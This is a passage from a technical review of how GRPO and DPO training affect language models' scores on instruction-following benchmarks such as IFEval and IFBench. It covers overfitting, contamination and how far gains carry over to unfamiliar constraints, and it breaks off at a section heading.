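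Suppose a prompt has three constraints and no answer meets all of them, but 4 of the 16 answers meet two and the other 12 meet one. As in the sleep example, the better answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the worse ones −0.58. The model moves towards answers that meet two constraints. These still fail the prompt, but answers that meet all three then become more likely in later groups. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* uses the share of constraints met as the reward, instead of the number. This doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, because all answers in a group have the same constraints and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

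Extra constraints also help once the model has become good at following them. At a success rate of 97% per constraint, all 16 answers pass in 61% of groups when the prompt has one constraint, but in only 9% when it has five. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than stopping at three, even though no IFEval prompt has more than three.

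Choosing prompts by difficulty can also produce mixed groups, without partial credit. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recent recipe for training a large open model, uses two to six constraints per prompt with a binary reward. It drops prompts that the model already passes in more than 80% of eight attempts, and those that a stronger teacher model fails in all four attempts. IFEval accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.5 during this stage, but the stage also included training on long conversations, partly graded by an LLM judge, so the gain can't be attributed to the checkers alone.

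GRPO can raise a model's scores by training it on the checkers' results. There are four possible explanations for why the gain on IFEval is so large, and more than one could be true.

### The reward and the benchmark use the same checks

The simplest explanation is that the model practises for the test. Its training prompts contain all 25 of IFEval's constraint types, and its reward comes from the same kind of program that later computes its score. The gains in individual groups of constraints are large:

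| Group in IFEval | Tülu 3 8B after DPO | After IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Length constraints | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| Keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| Change cases | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| Detectable format | 94.2 | 99.2 |

Pyatkin and colleagues also varied how closely the training matched the test. When they started from the 29 new types and added IFEval's types five at a time, the IFEval score was highest with all 25 included. They then kept the types but changed the numbers in the blanks. For example, a model might be trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on separate ranges consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. A model that had learned to count sentences in general should do about as well with a limit of 12 as with a limit of 30, so some of the gain seems tied to familiar values. Training on a wider range that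 included the test's values worked at least as well as training on the exact range.

Leaving out a whole group of constraints gave a less clear result. The IFEval score fell most without length constraints or keywords, and stayed at about 89.65 without letter-case or format constraints. Skill at some constraints may carry over from others, but format constraints also had little room to improve, and the model was weakest on length and keywords, which are among the most common groups in the test.

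The reward doesn't have to come from the same program. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, with checklists written by one language model and graded by another, and never used a rule-based checker in training. IFEval rose from 73.89 to 84.20 with a 20-billion-parameter grader and to 85.00 with a 120-billion-parameter one. These gains of 10 and 11 points are about as large as Tülu 3's, though Command R7B started from a lower score. The training prompts came with known constraints, which the graders did not see, so the model may still have practised familiar types of constraint.

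*VerIF* (2025) used both code checks and an LLM judge in training, on five broad kinds of constraint: length, keyword, format, content and style. Scores improved in most of IFEval's groups, though not for the response language or for how an answer starts and ends. The improvement was larger for the kinds of constraint that the training data covered. The full method reached 84.5 on IFEval, compared with 74.7 without the judge and 76.2 or 81.7 in two versions without the code checks. The judge therefore helped even though IFEval is scored only by code, which suggests that the similarity between the training checks and IFEval's checks isn't the only reason scores rise.

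So the identity of the checker probably matters little. Practice on the same types of constraint matters more.

### A skill that the model already had

Another possibility is that the model could already count words and avoid commas at least some of the time, and training only made it do so more reliably. GRPO depends to some extent on the model already having this ability, because it can only reinforce answers that the model already writes.

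The best evidence comes from base models, which have had no SFT or DPO. Pyatkin and colleagues ran IF-RLVR on three of them and on post-trained models from the same families. The first row pairs the Llama 3.1 base model with the Tülu 3 DPO model built on it.

| Family | Post-trained, before IF-RLVR | Post-trained, after IF-RLVR | Base model, after IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 92.2 | 88.2 |
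| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.7 | 89.1 | 87.8 |
| OLMo 2 | 61.7 | 74.5 | 70.4 |

The base models had seen no example answers in post-training, and the reward indicated only whether they had met a constraint, not how to meet it. Llama 3.1 still reached 88.2 and Qwen2.5 87.8, both well above the Tülu 3 model that had been through SFT and DPO. Pretraining must have supplied most of the skill, since pass-or-fail verdicts seem unlikely to have taught so much from scratch in a run of this length.

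The OLMo 2 results also suggest that practice on the test's constraint types is not enough, since the same recipe left both OLMo 2 models far behind the others.

The base models had the advantage of a prompt format that asked them to reason before answering, and they could use up to 10,240 tokens. A model that can plan a text before writing it is more likely to meet a word count, so some of the 88.2 may come from the reasoning. Pretraining for newer base models also often includes tasks that resemble benchmarks, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found for MMLU and GSM8K. Pyatkin and colleagues couldn't measure these three models' starting scores because base models have no chat format.

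Researchers disagree on the same question for reasoning tasks such as mathematics. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that RLVR raised the share of problems a model solves in one attempt but lowered the share it solves at least once in 256 attempts. It concludes that the base model could already reason in all the ways the trained model does. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes this, finding that training made some initially unsolvable problems solvable. The totals don't show this gain because other problems became unsolvable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by making the model more reliable at small steps, which it can chain together.

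That last argument applies well to constraints. A model that meets each of five constraints 60% of the time meets all five in 8% of its answers. If training raises each rate to 95%, the model meets all five 77% of the time. It has become more dependable at five skills it already had, though someone who looked only at complete successes might think it had acquired a new one. The gain on IFEval also seems better described as greater dependability, because most prompts have one or two constraints and the starting model already passed four prompts in five.

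### Accurate feedback without limit

Checkers grade responses accurately with very little compute. New prompts also take little compute to produce, since a program can generate a very large number of them by combining instructions and constraints.

Accuracy is probably the less important of these advantages. The gain in *Soft-SVeRL* was more than 10 points even with imperfect graders, and a grader six times as large added only 0.8 points.

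The quantity of training is a more plausible explanation. One pass over the data for IF-RLVR involved roughly 20 times as many answers to constraint prompts as Tülu 3's reward stage, and the same starting model gained far more from it. The comparison isn't clean, because the later IF-RLVR run also used a different algorithm, added constraint types and left out the mathematics.

Training with a reward also works on prompts that have no good example answer. Pyatkin and colleagues had five models answer their training prompts, and even the best, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, met every constraint on only 26% of them. Llama 3.1 405B did so on 21%. The models mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts, so training on example answers, or on pairs that need one fully correct answer, would have to skip most of the hard prompts, which GRPO with partial credit can use.

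### Learning from its own answers

In GRPO, the model learns from text it has just written. Ordinary DPO is offline: the answers are fixed before training starts, and they often come from other models. A passing answer from a 405-billion-parameter model and a failed one from an 8-billion-parameter model differ in tone, length and content as well as in whether they follow a rule such as "use no commas", and DPO may learn from any of these differences. Sixteen answers from one model to the same prompt are more alike, so the difference between a pass and a failure is more likely to involve the constraint. As the model improves, its new mistakes also appear in the next group of answers it trains on.

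Experiments on other tasks support this explanation. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained an 8B Llama model on mathematics with several methods. The model started at 47.4 on a set of 500 problems. Offline DPO raised its score to 53.7. Training on fresh answers raised it further, to 58.7 with DPO and 58.1 with GRPO, so the choice between those two methods made little difference.

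The evidence on IFEval itself is much weaker. In *Self-play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B on constraints that came with checking code, both written by a language model. When one model supplied the data, training on fresh answers gave an IFEval score of 46.6, compared with 44.7 for fixed answers. When GPT-4 supplied the data, the scores were 59.5 and 59.3. Switching to GPT-4's data therefore raised the score with fresh answers by about 13 points, far more than the gain from using fresh answers instead of fixed ones.

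In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with SFT on answers by Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the check. They found that a model can gain more from another model's answers than from its own.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on IFEval | 25.2 | 18.4 | 24.2 | 17.0 |
| Average loss on other tasks | 27.8 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 0.2 |

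SFT raised IFEval scores by about 7 points more in both cases, but the models lost more of their earlier abilities, and the Llama model lost a great deal. Learning from its own answers therefore seems to protect a model's other abilities, though it isn't necessary for a large gain on IFEval.

### GRPO and DPO on the same prompts

A matched comparison by Pyatkin and colleagues comes closest to separating these explanations. They trained with DPO and with GRPO on the same 31,751 prompts, using the same constraints and checkers. Each DPO pair consisted of an answer that met every constraint and another that missed at least one, both drawn from the five models mentioned above. GRPO used answers from the model being trained.

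| | Before | After DPO on the pairs | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, starting from the SFT model | 72.8 | 76.89 | 85.77 |
| IFEval, starting from the DPO model | 81.1 | 79.67 | 89.65 |
| IFBench, starting from the SFT model | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| IFBench, starting from the DPO model | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

When training started from the DPO model, GRPO scored 10 points higher on IFEval than further DPO, a difference of 54 prompts, and left about half as many failures. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraint types, GRPO led by 1.3 points, or about four prompts out of 300. At that level, a gap between two models typically has to be about 5 points to be significant. When training started from the SFT model, GRPO led by 8.9 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench, so it may have some advantage on unfamiliar constraints, but a much smaller one than on IFEval.

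The scores before training are harder to compare with the rest. The paper labels the results "strict", but it also uses that name for this set of training pairs, so the word may not refer to strict scoring. The 81.1 is a loose score in the Tülu 3 report. Further DPO may not have lowered the IFEval score, because the gap between 81.1 and 79.67 is smaller than the usual gap between loose and strict scores.

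GRPO's lead most likely comes from giving the model far more practice per prompt, with 16 new attempts each time and credit for partial success. Most of what the model gains from this practice is probably reliability on the constraint types it has practised, which leads to a high IFEval score because the training matches the test. Both methods used the same checkers, so neither the checkers' accuracy nor their match with the benchmark can explain the lead by itself. A better general ability to follow constraints doesn't explain it either, because that should have shown up on IFBench too.

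The experiment doesn't show how much fresh answers, the number of attempts and partial credit each contributed, because all three changed together. It also underused GRPO, because it included only prompts with at least one fully correct answer, which favored prompts with fewer constraints. Prompts with a single constraint accounted for 54% of the fully correct answers, and prompts with five accounted for 2%. The model trained on the full recipe scored 92.2 on IFEval, only 2.6 points higher than the model in the matched comparison, but it scored 44.6 on IFBench, 14 points higher. GRPO can therefore improve performance on unfamiliar constraints, but the IFEval score is a poor indicator of whether it has.

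## How models score on constraints they were not trained for

A model trained on IFEval's 25 constraint types may have improved at following constraints in general, or only at following those 25. Researchers have tried to find out which by changing the test. Some keep the constraint types but reword the prompts and alter the numbers. Others replace every constraint type, and a few also change the kind of task. Strong models score almost as well with new wording and numbers as with the originals. On new constraint types, the leading models of early 2025 scored less than half as high as on IFEval, but overfitting explains only part of that gap.

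### New wording and new numbers

IFEval++, released by Dong and colleagues in December 2025, has nine variants of each of the 541 IFEval prompts, three of each kind below. The examples are for the blog post about sleep.

- **Rephrasing** changes only the wording. The prompt asks for a "blog-style article" on the best strategies for sleeping well, still with at least 400 words.
- **Reconfiguration** changes the values in the constraint, for example to around 450 words. If the constraint has no values to change, as with an answer in JSON, the request changes instead.
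- **Distractor addition** adds a further requirement, such as plain text with one blank line between paragraphs. The checkers ignore the addition and test only the original constraint.

A language model wrote the variants, and another model, given the checkers' code, screened them for faults. When the researchers planted errors in 900 prompts, the screening caught 898.

The main score, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 groups in which a model passes the original prompt and all nine variants under strict scoring. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3%. This was the smallest drop among the 46 models tested, compared with 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

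Passing all ten prompts in a group is harder than passing one, even if none of them is unfamiliar, so these drops aren't necessarily evidence that models have learned IFEval's particular prompts. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, it would pass all ten 0.959¹⁰ ≈ 66% of the time. Its actual score is 12 points higher.

Assuming that a model passes each of the ten prompts in a group independently gives too low a baseline, because the variants of an easy prompt tend to be easy too. For Qwen3-0.6B, this assumption predicts 0.4%, but the model scored 22.2%. It is also unrealistic to assume that a model passes either all ten prompts or none. A model with no special familiarity with IFEval would score between the levels these two assumptions predict, as GPT-5 did.

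A better test of overfitting is whether a model passes a single variant less often than the original. Dong and colleagues don't report the pass rate on a single variant, but they do report how often models passed both the original and one variant. The pass rate on the variant alone must be at least that high.

| | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 95.9 | 92.1 | 58.0 |
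| Original and one rephrased variant | 93.3 | 89.6 | 47.5 |
| Original and one reconfigured variant | 93.7 | 89.6 | 46.6 |
| Original and one variant with a distractor | 93.0 | 88.0 | 46.0 |
| Original and all nine variants | 78.4 | 71.0 | 22.2 |

GPT-5 therefore passed at least 93.7% of the reconfigured prompts, so new values lowered its score by at most 2.2 points. New wording lowered it by at most 2.6 points and distractors by at most 2.9. The true losses are probably smaller, since GPT-5 must have passed some variants of prompts whose originals it failed. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same calculation gives a loss of up to 12 points, so it could have overfit more than GPT-5, but this doesn't prove that it overfit at all.

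Much of the drop in reliable@10 also occurs without any change to the prompt. In Dong and colleagues' test with ten answers to each unchanged prompt, repetition alone cost Llama 3.3 70B 6.5 of the 21 points that it lost on IFEval++, and it cost Qwen2.5-7B 20 of about 38. (The repeated answers involved random sampling and the IFEval++ answers didn't, so the split is approximate.)

A smaller experiment with word limits shows similar unsteadiness. Dong and colleagues took 48 prompts that set a length and varied the number from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B failed many prompts when "at most 600" words became "at most 610", even though any answer that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one. The model must therefore have been able to write a short enough answer. When the researchers let models try each prompt several times and used the checkers to pick a passing answer, Qwen3-8B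 and the even smaller Qwen3-4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B's single-attempt score with three attempts.

IFEval++ is more informative about overfitting when it reverses the ranking of two models. Llama 3.1 70B beat Gemma 3 27B on IFEval, but on IFEval++ Gemma passed 61.6% of the groups and Llama 57.1%. A model tuned to the original prompts would fall in the ranking like this, but so would a model that is less consistent.

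The strongest models don't seem to depend much on IFEval's exact wording or numbers. All ten prompts in a group use the same constraint types, so these results don't show whether the models depend on those types.

### New constraint types

Lambert and colleagues built IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution") to test Tülu 3 on constraints unlike those in its training data. The test has 52 new constraint types, each with its own checker. The 8B model scored 24.3 on it, compared with 82.4 on IFEval.

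In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Tülu 3, released IFBench. It has 300 prompts and 58 constraint types in seven groups. The last column of the table shows how often the 8B Tülu 3 model met the constraints after DPO, for the groups with published results.

| Group | Example | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Count | Mention at least a given number of different people by name | 45.3 |
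| Format | Nest parentheses, brackets and braces five levels deep | 35.2 |
| Sentence | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last | 13.3 |
| Words | Use only words whose length is a prime number | 7.0 |
| Ratio | Write two statements for every question | – |
| Copy | Repeat the request with its first word changed, and don't answer it | – |
| Custom | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order, one per line | – |

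Some constraint types came from people outside the team, who described what they had tried with chatbots. The researchers wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept only constraints that a Python function could check easily, and deliberately included difficult ones.

Most prompts combine one or two constraints with a real user's request from WildChat. The developers used conversations that weren't in the public version of WildChat, so that neither the requests nor the constraints would be in any model's training data. Annotators then checked that each constraint suited its request, since a rule about code makes no sense for a summary. The 11 constraint types in the "custom" group are complete tasks with no separate request.

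According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 256 of the 300 prompts in IFBench have one constraint and 44 have two. IFBench averages 1.15 constraints per prompt, compared with 1.5 on IFEval, so lower scores on IFBench can't be due to more constraints per prompt.

Scores were much lower all the same. Pyatkin and colleagues reported that GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, did better. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on a method for training models to follow complex instructions, gives exact prompt-level scores for two models from 2025:

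| | IFEval, strict | IFBench, strict | IFEval, loose | IFBench, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8 | 38.7 | 91.2 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.4 | 39.7 | 90.5 | 43.5 |

GPT-4.1 scores 49 points lower on IFBench than on IFEval under strict scoring, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 47 points lower. Both gaps are far larger than the sampling error of either test.

### Harder constraints or unfamiliar ones

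Pyatkin and colleagues concluded from the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores that most models overfit to IFEval. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because IFBench's constraints are also harder. Most people could write a recipe without commas, but few could write one using only words of two, three, five, seven or eleven letters. Even a model that had not been trained on constraints of any kind would probably score lower on IFBench than on IFEval.

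Models may also fail some constraints because they prioritize the main task. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A recipe that never repeats "the" or "sugar" is hard to follow, and many models write a usable recipe that breaks the constraint. A low score in such cases reflects the model's priorities as well as its skill.

One can separate familiarity from difficulty by changing a model's training and keeping both tests the same. If training on IFEval's constraint types teaches a general skill, scores on the new types should rise too, even if they start lower. Lambert and colleagues did this by leaving out of SFT their synthetic data, including the examples built on IFEval's constraint list. The table also shows the later training stages of the 8B model.

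| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT without the synthetic data | 53.6 | 18.0 | – |
| After SFT | 72.8 | 17.6 | 20.7 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | – | 25.5 |
| Final model | 82.4 | 24.3 | 28.9 |

The synthetic data added 19.2 points on IFEval and nothing on IFEval-OOD. The model learned to follow the constraints in that data, but this didn't carry over to other constraints. Difficulty can't explain the result, since neither test changed.

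The same figures give a rough idea of how much overfitting contributes. The gap between the two tests is 55.2 points with the synthetic data and 35.6 without it, so the data accounts for a little over a third of the gap. The rest comes from difficulty or from familiarity the model acquired elsewhere. IFEval had been public for a year by then, and similar prompts may have been in the pretraining data or the rest of the SFT data.

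IFEval-OOD is hard, but even if it had only 100 prompts, it would probably have shown an improvement as large as the one on IFEval. The data multiplied the odds of passing IFEval by 2.3, and the same increase in odds would have raised the IFEval-OOD score from 18% to about 34%. The experiment also removed the synthetic examples for mathematics and coding, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion much, because a general loss of ability should have lowered both scores.

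In the later training stages, by contrast, most of the improvement extended to unfamiliar constraints, even though these stages also trained the model on IFEval's constraint types. DPO raised IFEval by 8.3 points and IFBench by 4.8. The IFBench gain amounts to about 14 prompts, which is near the limit of what a 300-prompt test can distinguish. From SFT to the final model, IFEval rose by 9.6 points, IFEval-OOD by 6.7 and IFBench by 8.2. The odds of passing rose by a factor of about 1.75 on IFEval and about 1.5 on the other two tests. The gains on unfamiliar constraints may come from the general preference pairs, which rewarded instruction following of all kinds.

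The results for individual groups also suggest that difficulty doesn't fully explain the lower scores on IFBench. After DPO, the 8B model met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints but only 35.2% of IFBench's. Some of IFBench's format constraints are fiddly, like the nested brackets, but others look no harder than IFEval's title in double angle brackets. They include an emoji at the end of every sentence, capital letters for all major words, and a list that uses a given separator instead of bullet points. Difficulty is a much more plausible explanation for the model's 7.0% on the "words" group, which includes the requirements for words of prime length, ten palindromes, and alternating odd and even numbers of syllables.

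GPT-4.1's gap of nearly 50 points doesn't measure how much it overfit. Overfitting could account for more or less than a third of the gap, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the Tülu experiment on the model to find out. A change in the gap during training is more informative, as in the matched comparison where GRPO's large lead over DPO on IFEval nearly vanished on IFBench.

### Scores in 2026

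IFBench didn't stay hard for long. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, ranks models by its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores. It removed IFBench from the Index on 16 June because the benchmark no longer distinguished frontier models well enough.

Five weeks earlier, Ai2 had published a post on why Artificial Analysis used IFBench. In it, Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis says that most tests in the Index saturate within about six months but that IFBench had not saturated. The table shows scores from that post and two later sources.

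| Model | IFBench | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 (medium reasoning effort) | 83.3 | Artificial Analysis |
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9 | Artificial Analysis |
| MiniMax-M3 | 82.9 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1 | Artificial Analysis |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 77.0 | Meta |
| Gemma 4 31B | 76.0 | Meta |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9 | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.8 | Meta |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 54.3 to 58.6 | Artificial Analysis |

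The three scores from Meta come from its October report on a small open model, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). All three models have about 30 billion parameters, and Meta designed Muse Glimmer to run on a computer with 32 GB of graphics memory. All three score about twice as high as GPT-4.1 did under strict scoring. Muse Glimmer leads Gemma by three prompts, so the two are effectively tied.

OpenAI has also published figures for a newer model. GPT-6.2 followed the instructions in 78.1% of particularly challenging prompts, compared with 62.5% for GPT-6, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says GPT-6.2 is better at following complicated instructions in ChatGPT*. The article doesn't name the test, so the figures can't be compared with IFBench scores.

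Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench outside the Index. Its methodology page lists 294 prompts, six fewer than the original, with five answers to each. In late November 2026, its results page, *IFBench Benchmark*, ranked Grok 4.3 first. The top score had risen by only 0.4 points since May, or about one prompt. With 294 prompts, a score of 83.3% has a standard error of up to 2.2 points, so the top three models are indistinguishable.

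"Saturation" is a slightly odd description of these results, because in May the Claude models and Grok 4.20 were more than 24 points apart. Newer models may have narrowed that gap by June. The problem with the test may have been that differences in scores had little to do with general ability. Claude Opus 4.7 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index at 57 points but scored about 20 points lower on IFBench. Jackson says that scores cluster by model family. He thinks that training for coding or tool use, which gets most of the developers' attention, does little to improve instruction following.

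IFEval itself has been close to its ceiling for longer. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed 64 models in June 2026, and Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with 95.0. Because some of IFEval's prompts are faulty, the practical ceiling is about 98, so the leading models can gain about three more points, or 16 prompts.

### Can IFBench still count as held out?

Pyatkin and colleagues withheld the requests and the constraint types from developers until July 2025. Since then, anyone has been able to download the prompts and checkers and read the full list of constraint types in the paper. A developer could generate any number of new prompts from that list and use the checkers as rewards, as others had done with IFEval.

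*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) combines the 58 types with IFEval's 25 to generate prompts near the limit of what a model can do, and calls the original checkers directly. This is good practice for testing, because the team had earlier written its own version of the IFEval checkers and noticed three bugs in it only by comparing it with the original. The checkers are just as easy to reuse in training.

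The 11 "custom" types are the most exposed to memorization because they have no values that can be changed. One asks for the multiples of 7 between 10 and 50, and another asks for the European capitals north of 45 degrees latitude, in order, so a model can memorize the answers. A type such as "use at least N different names" still requires a model to handle new values of N and new requests.

A benchmark can pass a contamination screen even if the model was trained on its constraint types. Meta screened all the benchmarks in the Muse Glimmer report, but the table of results doesn't describe the method. As with IFEval, a search for shared runs of words would miss new prompts that use the same constraint types.

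Even on the day of release, the line between familiar and unfamiliar constraints was blurred. Pyatkin and colleagues describe IFTrain, their set of 29 training types, as separate from IFBench, but several types in one closely resemble types in the other:

| IFTrain, for training | IFBench, for testing |
|---|---|
| Put a keyword in a given position in a given sentence | The same |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
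| Include a palindrome | Include ten palindromes of at least five letters |
| Don't repeat any word | Don't repeat any word more than a given number of times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |

A model trained on IFTrain has therefore practised one IFBench constraint directly and several others in a simpler form. Most of the 58 types have no such close counterpart in IFTrain, but even IFBench is not fully held out.

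Whether IFBench is held out also depends on the model. It was held out for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet because their developers finished them before IFBench was released. It can still be held out for an open model if the developers publish the training data and the constraint types aren't in it. Outsiders can't tell whether it is held out for a closed model from 2026.

The rise from about 39% for GPT-4.1 to 83% for Grok 4.3 could therefore have several causes. Models have improved in general, and those at the top of the table reason before they answer, which should help them count words or plan the first letter of each sentence. Developers may also have trained on a wider range of constraints, or on IFBench's own. The large differences between model families suggest that training on constraints plays a part, since general ability alone would have put Claude Opus 4.7 near Gemini 3.1 Pro.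 These differences don't show whether that training used IFBench's constraint types or only similar ones.

### Familiar constraints in unfamiliar tasks

Changing the task can make a test harder without new constraint types. In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues placed 54 of IFBench's types in conversations of up to seven user turns. They dropped the other four because they don't combine with free topics or other constraints. Their reasons also point to weaknesses in IFBench. For example, the checker for nested bullet points fails any answer with an asterisk outside a bullet marker, so a single word in bold makes an answer fail. Another type requires a set amount of overlap in three-character sequences with the request, and whether an answer achieves this depends mostly on its length.

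Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.4% on ComplexIF, well below the 77.1% that Artificial Analysis measured on IFBench. The settings differed, and 54% of ComplexIF tasks have two or three constraints, while only 15% of IFBench prompts have two. But ComplexIF was filtered for solvable tasks, which should have made it easier. A model that had fully mastered these constraint types would not score so much lower when they appear in a conversation, so a high score on IFBench seems to depend partly on its short, single-turn prompts.

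Results within IFBench also vary with the form of the prompt. In a second version of the test, the model sees a request with a finished answer and must rewrite that answer to meet a constraint. One Qwen model that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained on single-turn prompts scored 45.9 on the standard version and 71.7 on the rewriting version, apparently because an odd constraint is easier to meet when the content is already written.

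*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) moved further away from IFEval with LIFT-Bench, 784 tasks that each ask for a document on a given topic. In the "structured" tasks, the prompt provides an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. For a document on the ice hockey world championships, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and cover the first official event. Programs check some of the constraints, and a judge model checks the rest, including those on content. The "flat" tasks have no outline, and every constraint applies to the whole document, as in IFEval. The score is a weighted share of constraints met, so it gives partial credit.

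| | Structured | Flat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

Frontier models did well on the structured tasks, even though these had many more constraints in total. GPT-5.5 still scored 0.91 on long documents with the most constraints per section. This is some evidence against the idea that strong models can only handle prompts like IFEval's. But many of the individual constraints, such as the keyword count and the response language, are similar to IFEval's, so the tasks are new mainly in how they arrange the constraints.

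The flat scores are harder to interpret. GPT-5 nano, a small and cheap model, matches GPT-5.5 on the flat tasks and scores higher on them than on the structured tasks. Goldstein and colleagues found that the number of constraints doesn't explain the drop for the closed models. Some requirements that suit one section may be awkward for an entire document, and strong models may handle these differently from weak ones. The judge's F1 score against human annotators was 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement, so judging errors could also account for some of the differences between models. Until someone separates these causes, the low flat scores are weak evidence that frontier models struggle with unfamiliar constraints.

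## Which kinds of training carry over to new constraints

A model can get better at constraints it was not trained on. The 8B Tülu 3 model scored 25.5 on IFBench after DPO and 44.6 after IF-RLVR, a gain of about 57 prompts out of 300. Its training used IFEval's 25 constraint types and the 29 in IFTrain, and only a few of these closely match any in IFBench. How much carries over seems to depend on how varied and difficult the training prompts are, and even more on whether the model reasons before it answers.

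### Gains by group

Pyatkin and colleagues published scores for four of IFBench's seven groups of constraints. The last column is for a Qwen base model that went straight from pretraining to IF-RLVR.

| | Tülu 3 8B after DPO | Tülu 3 8B after IF-RLVR | Qwen2.5 7B base after IF-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark | 25.5 | 44.6 | 53.7 |
| Count | 45.3 | 53.1 | 67.7 |
| Format | 35.2 | 64.3 | 68.1 |
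| Sentence | 13.3 | 36.7 | 71.1 |
| Words | 7.0 | 48.1 | 67.0 |

(The paper's introduction gives totals of 45.9 and 54.7 for the two trained models, but its results tables give 44.6 and 53.7. The 45.9 belongs to a third model, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.)

The largest gain for Tülu 3, 41 points, is in the "words" group. Some of it probably comes from practice on similar constraints, because three of the group's 13 types have close counterparts in IFTrain. But if every type appears equally often, going from always failing those three to always passing them would add only 23 points, so at least 18 points must come from the other ten, less familiar types.

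The "format" group gained 29 points, although it overlaps even less with the training types. One of its 14 types, which requires choosing the answer from several given options, resembles IFEval's fixed set of replies, but most of the others have no obvious counterpart. Counting improved by only 8 points, although IFTrain includes several counting constraints. The "sentence" group has just three types, so its scores are based on few prompts.

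The Qwen model scored at least 67.0 in all four groups but only 53.7 overall, so it probably did much worse in the other three. The largest of those three is the "custom" group of complete tasks, such as listing the start dates of Napoleon's battles, which requires facts that practice with constraints can't teach.

Tülu 3 improved nearly as much on unfamiliar constraints as on familiar ones. Its odds of passing rose by a factor of 2.4 on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, and 2.8 on IFEval, which tests familiar ones. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* reports similar results from later runs on five model set-ups, where the average IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 44.9.

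### Changing the training prompts

In one series of experiments, Pyatkin and colleagues varied only how many of IFEval's constraint types they added to IFTrain's 29 in the training data. The number added affected the IFBench score less than the IFEval score. Training on more of a test's types therefore seems to help mainly on that test, with no obvious harm elsewhere. No run used IFEval's types alone, so the series doesn't show how much of the IFBench gain is due to IFTrain.

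Another series varied the maximum number of constraints per prompt from one to six. The best IFBench score came from training with more than one constraint per prompt, even though 85% of IFBench prompts have only one. Training on several constraints at once therefore seems to help models follow a single unfamiliar one. This may be partly because prompts with several constraints less often produce groups of answers with identical rewards.

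The experiments with value ranges and missing categories are less informative about new constraint types, because Pyatkin and colleagues describe only their effect on IFEval. Scores were lower after training on separate ranges, so a skill can fail to carry over fully even from one number to another within the same constraint type. Training on a wider range avoided this problem.

Leaving out letter-case or format constraints had a smaller effect than leaving out length or keyword constraints. This is weak evidence that a model learns letter case and format from other constraints, because the overall score would hardly have moved even if the model had learned nothing about them. With the full recipe, the letter-case score rose from 82.9 to 92.0, but this group makes up only 89 of IFEval's 834 constraints, so losing the whole gain would lower instruction-level accuracy by 1.0 point. The same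 calculation gives 0.9 points for format, 3.1 for keywords and 3.5 for length. The published pattern is therefore what one would see if nothing carried over between groups. Separate scores for the omitted group would show whether anything did.

### Why one GRPO run reached only 30.6

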